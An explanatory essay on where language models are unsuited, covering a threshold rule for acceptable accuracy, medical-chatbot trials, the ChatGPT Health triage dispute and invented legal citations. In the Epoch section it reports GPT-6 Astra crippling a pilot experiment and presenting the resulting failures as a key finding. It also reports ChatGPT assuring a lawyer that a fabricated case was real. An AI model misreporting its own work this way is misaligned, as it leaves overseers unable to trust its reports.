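# Where language models should not be used: how developers, users and governments decide

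## What makes a language model unsuited to a task

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. This lets it answer questions, write code or draft a letter. Many models now also work as agents, which means they operate other software, such as a browser, a database or an email account.

People use language models for many kinds of tasks, including some where a mistake can deprive someone of their health, money or liberty. Some of those uses have gone badly, and companies, courts and legislatures have ruled certain uses out. Judging whether they ruled out the right ones requires a precise definition of "unsuited", because "the model isn't good enough" can mean at least two different things.

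Capability is what a model can do at its best on a kind of task. Reliability is how consistently a system gets the task right under the conditions in which people use it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method, mostly measure capability, and a highly capable model can still be unreliable. By early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of job tasks from across the US economy. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave agents of that period three tasks from Ho's own job. They failed all three. One task was to copy a finished article into a newsletter platform. An agent moved the main text correctly but made up the footnotes, and at one point had the cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.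 Current models would probably do better at the copying, but a benchmark score still doesn't measure how often an agent will make serious mistakes in actual use.

Reliability also depends on the system a model is used in, which includes its instructions, the documents and tools it can use, and the person who reads the output. If a model gives a dose that is ten times too high, a pharmacist will probably notice the error, but a patient may take it. Whether a model is safe for medical questions therefore depends on who is asking and what happens after it answers.

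### Four grounds for ruling a use out

The most obvious reason not to use a language model for a task is that it makes errors too often for the stakes. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, in which human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%, and models newer than Fable 5 are now out, so any limits based on error rates need to be updated regularly. An 84% failure rate may be tolerable if the client wants a rough sketch to react to, but it is intolerable in a high-stakes use, meaning one in which an error can seriously affect someone's health,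 rights, money, safety or access to services.

Even when errors are rare, a use can also be unsuitable because the user cannot detect them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on professional tax work, opens with an example. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to 250,000 dollars of gains if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement, but it did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she would lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed past then. Anna asked because she doesn't know the rule, so she has no way to notice the omission, whereas a programmer would notice code that crashes on the first run.

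A model may also lack information that the task requires. The right dose may depend on a patient's kidney function, or the worth of a contract on a spoken side agreement, and if nobody typed that in, the model can reason flawlessly and still give the wrong answer. A human professional would often learn it by looking at the patient or phoning the client. A more capable model helps only if it asks for the missing information. Otherwise it needs access to the records, which in some settings nobody can or should give it.

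Some roles also call for a person who can answer for the decision, however accurate the model is. That person must be able to explain the decision under questioning, reconsider it, and lose a licence or a post over it. Sentencing a defendant is the standard example. One objection is that the organisation behind the model can take responsibility instead. This works well enough for compensation, since a company can pay damages, but less well where the person affected has a claim to reasons from whoever actually decided. A harder objection is that if the model makes fewer mistakes than the judge, insisting on the judge means accepting more wrong sentences. That is true, and anyone who argues for keeping the judge on this ground has to acknowledge it openly. Claiming that the model is also inaccurate avoids the objection, and the claim fails once the model improves.

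### How accurate is accurate enough

For the first three grounds there is a simple rule from expected value. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gets the task right, $B$ the benefit if it does, $C$ the cost if it doesn't, and $A$ the value of the best alternative, which might be a professional, a search engine or doing nothing. Using the model yields $pB - (1-p)C$ on average. It is at least as good as the alternative when

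$$pB - (1-p)C \ge A,$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \ge \frac{A + C}{B + C}.$$

For an email draft, with $B = 10$, $C = 5$ and $A = 0$, the threshold is 5/15, or 0.33. A model that writes a usable draft one time in three meets it, because a bad draft wastes little more than the time it takes to read and delete. For a drug dose, with $B = 10$, $C = 10{,}000$ and $A = 5$, the threshold is 10,005/10,010, or 0.9995, which allows one error in about 2,000 uses. These numbers are invented and the units arbitrary, but a model that is right 99% of the time would far exceed the threshold for the email and make about twenty times as many errors as the threshold for the dose allows.

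The threshold can depend heavily on $A$. People often defend medical uses by pointing out that many patients have no doctor to ask. This defence is weaker than it sounds if going without advice neither helps nor harms the patient ($A = 0$), because the threshold for the dose then drops only to 0.999. If going without is itself dangerous, say $A = -1{,}000$, the threshold drops to 0.90 and the defence is strong. If the alternative is a human who does the same task with the same benefits and costs, the rule reduces to whether the model errs more often than the human.

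Checking the output changes the sums. Suppose a check costs 1 and catches 90% of errors, and count a caught error as worth nothing either way. Only a tenth of the errors now do harm, so the threshold for the drug dose becomes

$$p \ge \frac{A + 1 + 0.1C}{B + 0.1C} = \frac{1{,}006}{1{,}010} \approx 0.996,$$

or one error in about 250. This is the arithmetic case for human review, in which a person checks a model's output, with power to change it, before it takes effect. It depends heavily on the 90%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, eats directly into that figure, and a reviewer who catches only half the errors leaves the threshold at about 0.9992, most of the way back to where it started. For someone in Anna's position, who can't recognise the error at all, checking her own answer buys nothing. The cost matters too: the model beats the alternative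 by at most 5 in this example, so a check that costs more than 5 makes the model pointless at any accuracy.

By contrast, a success rate that is excellent for one answer can be poor for an agent that works unattended on a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and all of them must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require each step to succeed 99.99% of the time. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nothing repairs them. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better than 37%, sometimes much better.

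The rule can include accountability, which $p$ doesn't measure, as a loss $K$ that someone bears even when the answer is right. This raises the threshold to $(A + C + K)/(B + C)$. Once $K$ is larger than $B - A$, the threshold passes 1 and no level of accuracy is enough. This is a fair account of what people mean when they say that a machine should never do a certain job, but it doesn't determine how large $K$ is.

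The awkward part in practice is finding $p$. It has to be the success rate on cases like the one at hand, in the setting at hand, and a benchmark average is a crude substitute. (A model's own stated confidence is another possible source, if it turns out to track success.)

### Uneven ability in the best current models

Performance on one task is a poor guide to $p$ for another, because models' strengths don't match human intuitions about what is easy. The most direct recent evidence comes from Epoch, which tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the October round, six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning, with roughly the context a new hire would get and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

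*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's overall capability index, so a high rank did not guarantee acceptable work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) quantifies the shortfall in the October round, when the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

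That percentage is the share of items on a grading sheet that the work satisfied, though it is easy to misread as a value of $p$. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would reject or send back a piece of work at 65%. The probability of an acceptable result, which the rule needs, was much lower. They also describe a hard-to-detect error. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs could return no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

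Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. This fits the rule, since a bad chart does little harm and anyone on the staff can spot it. Eleven tasks from one research group with exacting tastes are weak evidence about law or nursing, but the same pattern of better results on well-defined work than on open-ended work appears elsewhere. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested models on 40 whole projects and found that most recent models did well on the structured parts, while overall success varied considerably by model.

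A model's ability also varies by field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that covers 11 fields, from chip design to law, but call it bad at software engineering. Even within a single task, performance can depend on difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the basic setting and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. A deployer who tested a model only on ordinary cases could therefore overestimate how well it would handle hard ones in production.

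The gaps in language models' abilities are also getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) rates Fable 5.2 as often expert and finds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Such mistakes are now less frequent, but people who check a model's work by looking for them are likely to miss the weaknesses that remain.

### Two earlier ideas

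In 2019, before language-model chatbots were widely used, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a short document stating its intended uses, its measured performance for different groups of people, and the uses that are out of scope. Many developers adopted the format. A card can inform deployers, but it can't make them follow it. Out-of-scope uses are also much harder to list for a language model, which will attempt almost any task, than for a single-purpose model such as a smile detector.

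In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that debates about AI ethics and policy tended to assume that the systems worked, when many harms came from products that did not do what their sellers claimed. On this view, whether a system works should be asked before whether its use is fair. Microsoft's *Understanding LLMs*, guidance from the time of GPT-3, advised against any use that puts a model's output directly in front of end users. It urged particular care where users lack the knowledge to verify the output, as with medical or legal advice. Companies almost entirely ignored the general advice, but the narrower concern about readers who can't verify what they read has held up better.

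### Who can draw the line

The developer, the company that trains a model and offers access to it, can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also set contractual rules, called a usage policy, on what customers may use its models for, and close the accounts of customers who break them. Its weakness is that, although it knows the model well, it knows very little about the hospital or law office using it.

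The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the model in a product or process, knows the setting and has the most detailed control. It chooses which tasks to give the model, what the model can read and change, and whether a person reviews the output. But the deployer usually gets $B$ while someone else bears much of $C$. A company that saves money by using a model for customer advice doesn't bear all the losses when the advice is wrong, so if it counts only its own gains and losses when applying the rule, it will set the threshold too low.

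Users can choose not to ask a model, or can check its answers, and for low-stakes tasks that is often enough. Users who can't detect the errors have little influence. Governments can use liability to change a deployer's incentives, or they can regulate directly by banning a use, requiring a licence, or attaching duties to a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider declares for it. Legislation is slow, though, and a threshold set for this year's models may be wrong for next year's.

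The model itself can decline to answer, ask for what is missing, or pass the case to a person. This is attractive because it works case by case, at the moment of use, which no policy or statute can do. It matters more as models take over work that nobody watches step by step. OpenAI, for example, presents GPT-6 Astra as able to fill out online forms, update customer records and help install software autonomously. But the model has to recognise when its own work falls short, and in the pilot experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own setup for a discovery.

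## Medical advice for the public from chatbots

By January 2026 about 40 million people a day were consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT about medical matters, according to OpenAI figures in Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Burn Cash to Try to Dominate AI Health Care* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and may not know which other symptoms a doctor would want to hear about. Errors the user can't detect and information the model doesn't have, two of the grounds for ruling out a use, are therefore concerns here even if the model knows a lot of medicine.

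Most such conversations are about what the problem might be and how soon the person needs to see someone. Sorting cases by urgency is called triage. Under-triage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is, can kill. Over-triage mostly wastes a trip and a doctor's time, though with 40 million users a day that waste is also substantial.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot for medical advice. It reports a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an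 ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot to consult: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or what they already knew. Each group produced 600 answers.

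When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, and did so in a little under half of their answers. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that nobody should miss. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

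In the threshold rule, $p$ should be how often a person using the model reaches the right answer, not 94.9%, and the control group supplies the value of the alternative, $A$. Compared with that group, people using the chatbots were worse at naming the problem and no measurably better or worse at deciding what to do. The second result matters more for health, since a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong idea of what they have will still see a doctor there. The trial therefore shows no benefit from the chatbots, even though the models got most of the answers right on their own, but it doesn't show that they led people into more dangerous decisions than a search engine would have.

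### Where the information was lost

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could see where cases went wrong. A relevant condition came up in the chat in 65.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. Working alone, each model had named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases. So in about a quarter of cases the participant never received a correct suggestion, and in roughly half of the rest the participant's final answer was still wrong.

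To examine the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors take a history because patients don't know what is relevant. A model that answers the opening message without asking questions leaves the patient to choose which facts to report.

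The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

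The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions, which they were poorly placed to do. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant's explanation was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

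These users were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, so they may have been less careful than people who are really ill and have more reason to try. But people who are really ill may also be frightened, in pain or looking after a child, and a product for the general public has to work for anyone who uses it.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers commonly test medical knowledge with questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions on the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly scored above the 60% that a human needs to pass. These scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models in the trial. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language,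 and the grader reads the model's choice directly, so the exam leaves out both steps at which information was lost in the trial.

A more promising substitute is a simulated patient, where a second language model plays the person asking for help. The researchers ran 300 such conversations on the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs gave the right course of action or all ten gave a wrong one. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people would choose a course of action, and it didn't predict whether people would name the condition. Simulated patients have the whole scenario in their instructions, so they presumably don't leave out symptoms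 such as the stiff neck.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are several generations behind the models people use in December 2026. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do, but doubt that higher exam scores will lead to better results for real users. A better model could reduce the first loss by asking the right questions and the second by committing to clear advice instead of offering a list. Finding out whether current models do either well enough requires studies with human participants.

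A much larger trial with a newer model ended in July 2025. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people. In the design described in Veeva's listing, each participant reads one of 48 short cases, makes a first guess, consults either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then revises the guess. Comparing the two guesses separates what the tool added from what the person already knew, which the Oxford design could not do, so this trial's results are the most worth looking for.

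Tests without human participants suggest that newer models still differ considerably on serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on patients' respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk answers from each model, under-triage occurred in 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. Consistency was a weakness of the previous generation. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment that gave GPT-5 each case several times. In 42% of cases, the model was right on some attempts and wrong on others.

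### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions. Its stated functions included triage, and it was designed to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Less than seven weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure was widely repeated and needs close examination.

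The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They gave the product 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, which produced 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family downplayed the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. The product had to choose one of four levels: A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now).

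Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their single correct answer, and those four covered two situations: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were too low, including 28 on asthma. The variants of one vignette share nearly all their medical content, so the 64 answers are much closer to a test of two cases than of 64.

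A supplementary test in the same study covered four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. None of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers in this test under-triaged the case. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in practice, because neither set is a sample of the emergencies people bring to it. The difference between the two sets of results does support a narrower claim by Ramaswamy and colleagues, that the product recognised classic presentations but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, its answer mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

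### What the replication changed

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected to the way the test put its questions. It demanded a single letter, told the product to use only the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. Nobody talks to a chatbot like that. They took the same 60 vignettes, one variant of each, and ran them through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under four formats. They kept the medical facts fixed and varied whether the message had its original wording or read like a patient's, and whether the model answered with a letter or in prose. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted the prose answers to letters. On the four emergency vignettes, the rates of under-triage were:

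| Message | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The 50% in the last cell is weaker support for the original result than it appears. Every one of those too-low answers was scored C, but many gave more urgent advice than that score suggests. For symptom-only asthma, the advice was to be seen the same day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. This counted as a miss because the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers were also conditional. A typical answer for suspected ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high or couldn't be checked. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers made the urgent step depend on information the model hadn't been given.

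The replication shows that the measured under-triage rate can triple with the format while the facts of the case stay the same, which is reason enough not to quote 52% as a property of chatbots in general. It shows less about ChatGPT Health itself, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four variants they used, so the comparable figure is 25%, based on four answers. Their design also can't separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring, because the model gave a new answer for each format and judges assessed only the prose answers. In an earlier version of the paper, they blamed the failures on format and "not model capability", but they withdrew that claim and narrowed the title after running the full set of cases.

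They also question the answer key. The emergency doctor who audited a sample of the replies did not agree that the asthma case had to be a D. If that doctor is right, most of the original 33 errors weren't errors. One auditor's disagreement doesn't settle the question, though, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had the support of three physicians working from published guidelines, and they hold that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. Both groups agree that when asthma was described by symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health answered C in 15 of 16 variants and the six other models mostly answered C in every format.

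The defence of conditional advice is partly fair, since a nurse on a phone line might also say "Go now if your glucose is above 250". But the nurse stays on the line, while a chatbot leaves the user to act on the answer, and the Oxford participants failed to carry through about half of the correct suggestions at that step. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recognise this problem and call for tests in which scripted patients answer the model's questions before anyone scores its advice.

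Two of the original findings don't depend on the 52%. The first is that in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often when a friend or relative in the message made light of the symptoms (13.3% of answers against 3.3%), and somewhat more of the changes were towards less urgent care than towards more urgent care. The second is that a banner linking to a US suicide helpline appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old who mentioned thoughts of taking pills, it appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal lab results, which have no bearing on the risk. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, it appeared for four, and it was more reliable for a patient who had named no method than for those who had. Triage can be a matter of clinical opinion, but the missing banner was a failure of a safety feature. The replication doesn't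 bear on this finding, because it used models without the product around them.

### Psychiatric emergencies and high confidence

A larger test, in psychiatry, found far fewer missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models rate 112 cases on a similar four-level scale. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Among cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians rated as emergencies, the rate was 8.1%. In the missed cases, the models often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but justified a lower rating by the absence of a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent.

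Of 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases the most. The models ranked the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels, which a developer can adjust. Given the harm a missed emergency can do, it is better to err towards urgency, up to the point where people stop believing the advice.

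The researchers also asked each model how confident it was. Of the available ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A safeguard that passed a case to a human whenever the model reported low confidence would have caught none of them.

The 5.5% probably makes the models look better than they are in one respect. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 15 models tested, wrote the messages, which contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. A person in crisis is unlikely to write anything so complete. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant, though the study covered none of Microsoft's products and its main funding came from the UK AI Security Institute.

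### Doing nothing is also dangerous

The triage tests leave out the alternative, $A$. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, included one in their benchmark. They took 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, anonymized them, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A model could do harm by recommending something dangerous or omitting something necessary.

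The latest version covers 20 recent or notable models and four medical search tools that look up sources before answering. Their recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the medical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete plan looks just like a complete one. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

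These figures measure what could happen if somebody followed the plan exactly and did nothing else. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the model had only implied it. The questions also came from doctors, who had already examined the patient and picked out what mattered. So the benchmark supports a fairly strong case for letting a doctor with no specialist available consult a model, and a weaker case for letting a patient with no doctor do so, because the patient's message would be much worse than the ones in the test.

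Wu and colleagues tested the first of those uses in a randomised study of 101 US physicians. Those with access to AI wrote better plans than those restricted to conventional resources. They still scored below the best models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations the model had given them. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it. If they had adopted every recommendation it raised, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's. As in the Oxford study, correct suggestions from the chat were missing from final answers, but the doctors did better than their control group, while the members of the public in Oxford did not. The likeliest reason seems to be that doctors know what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to doubt, though the two studies also used models released more than a year apart.

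Some medical training may be enough for a person to benefit from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases with or without a model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Results for clinicians more broadly are mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the existing trials and found that models improved documentation, but that roughly 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. There is also a separate risk that clinicians will accept wrong advice.

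### The case for allowing it

Barring chatbots from health questions would send people back to whatever they used before, which wasn't very good either. The Oxford control group chose the wrong course of action more than half the time. Older symptom checkers, which ask users a fixed series of questions, also give unsafe advice. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* compares them with doctors' judgements on 37 emergency department patients. Ada gave unsafe advice to 5 of them, WebMD to 7, GPT-4 to 8 and the older GPT-3.5 to 15. With so few patients, the differences between the first three are negligible.

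The stakes also vary widely between health questions. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists uses where chatbots can help: explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor usually sees the patient afterwards and can correct a mistake, so $C$ is small and a moderately accurate model meets the threshold. When someone asks at midnight whether chest pain can wait until morning, nobody checks the answer before they act on it, so $C$ is larger.

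Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says its findings are no reason to abandon AI health tools altogether. It advises people to seek care directly for chest pain, shortness of breath, severe allergic reactions or a changed mental state, and not to rely on a chatbot alone. A frightened person can follow advice based on symptoms, unlike a rule about the model's accuracy.

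On the evidence so far, it would be hard to justify either a general ban on chatbots answering health questions or the sale of a chatbot to the public as a triage service. Supporters of a ban would have to show that the alternatives lead to better decisions, but the Oxford trial found them equal on the most important decision. A company selling a triage service would have to show that real users do better with it than with a search engine, and the trial found no such improvement with the models of 2024. Evidence from live care could change either judgement, but Basu (2026), commenting on a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits, calls such evidence scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial across 16 clinics in Kenya, but the model in that trial supported clinicians and did not advise the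 public.

### Disclaimers and dedicated products

For years the main safeguard was a disclaimer telling users that the chatbot was not a doctor, but these disclaimers have almost disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put the same medical questions to successive generations of models. The 2022 models included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers, and the 2025 models in fewer than 1%.

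How much the loss of disclaimers matters is debatable. A warning on every answer doesn't help users pick out the bad ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that millions of people use these products for triage despite explicit disclaimers. But the disclaimers did remind users that someone else should make the decision. If developers dropped them because their models had become more accurate, they were relying on the kind of measurement that failed to predict how well the Oxford participants would do.

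Developers have since moved towards products made for health. ChatGPT Health is the best known, and Caixin Global describes a crowded Chinese market that includes "Future Doctor", which offers diagnoses and treatment advice. A dedicated product can more easily draw on medical records, insist on certain questions before answering, or show a crisis line when the conversation calls for it than a general chatbot can. The records and required questions would help supply the missing information. But a health product also encourages people to bring it serious questions, and the inconsistent appearance of the crisis banner shows that a safeguard still needs testing in combination with whatever else a user might type.

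So far, developers have mainly decided when chatbots should give the public medical advice, and they have moved towards allowing more use. Governments have restricted only narrow uses, as Illinois did by banning therapy by AI, and people who blame a chatbot's medical advice for harm have begun to sue. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before it goes on sale, as medical devices do. Bean and colleagues want developers and regulators to require tests with real users before release. No outside body had done either for ChatGPT Health before its release. According to Mount Sinai, the February study was the first independent safety evaluation of the product, which the public was already using by then.

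## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers are much better placed than patients to catch a chatbot's mistakes. They support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a citation normally includes the details needed to find the decision, so anyone can check in a minute or two whether it exists. Courts still keep receiving documents that cite decisions a language model made up. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations.

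### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what they did next.

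Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's legal database, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it produced a general argument that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT supplied them, with invented quotations and the names of real judges. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether any such cases existed.

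The invented opinions were flawed. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as a precedent. But Schwartz had only excerpts of the opinions when he wrote the brief, and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed it, read it for style and did not look up any of the cases.

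Avianca's lawyers replied in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and ordered copies. Before answering the order, Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and found nothing, but the two lawyers still filed excerpts from ChatGPT as if they came from real decisions.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was and that the main legal databases carried it. His first affidavit implied that this exchange had misled him before he filed, but his second placed it after Judge Castel had threatened penalties, when Schwartz already suspected the truth. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith, though people often retell the case as one in which the chatbot reassured a worried lawyer. Whenever he asked, the answer added almost no independent evidence that *Varghese* existed, because a chatbot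 without access to case records produces a "yes" in the same way as it produces a citation.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them for filing the cases without checking them and then continuing to defend them, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem promptly. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

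### The count since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

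Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases from dozens of countries, including 1,492 from the United States. People without a lawyer had filed 885 of the US cases, or 59%. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

The total now seems to be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better models and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. The most recent figures will probably rise as older decisions are found. They also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

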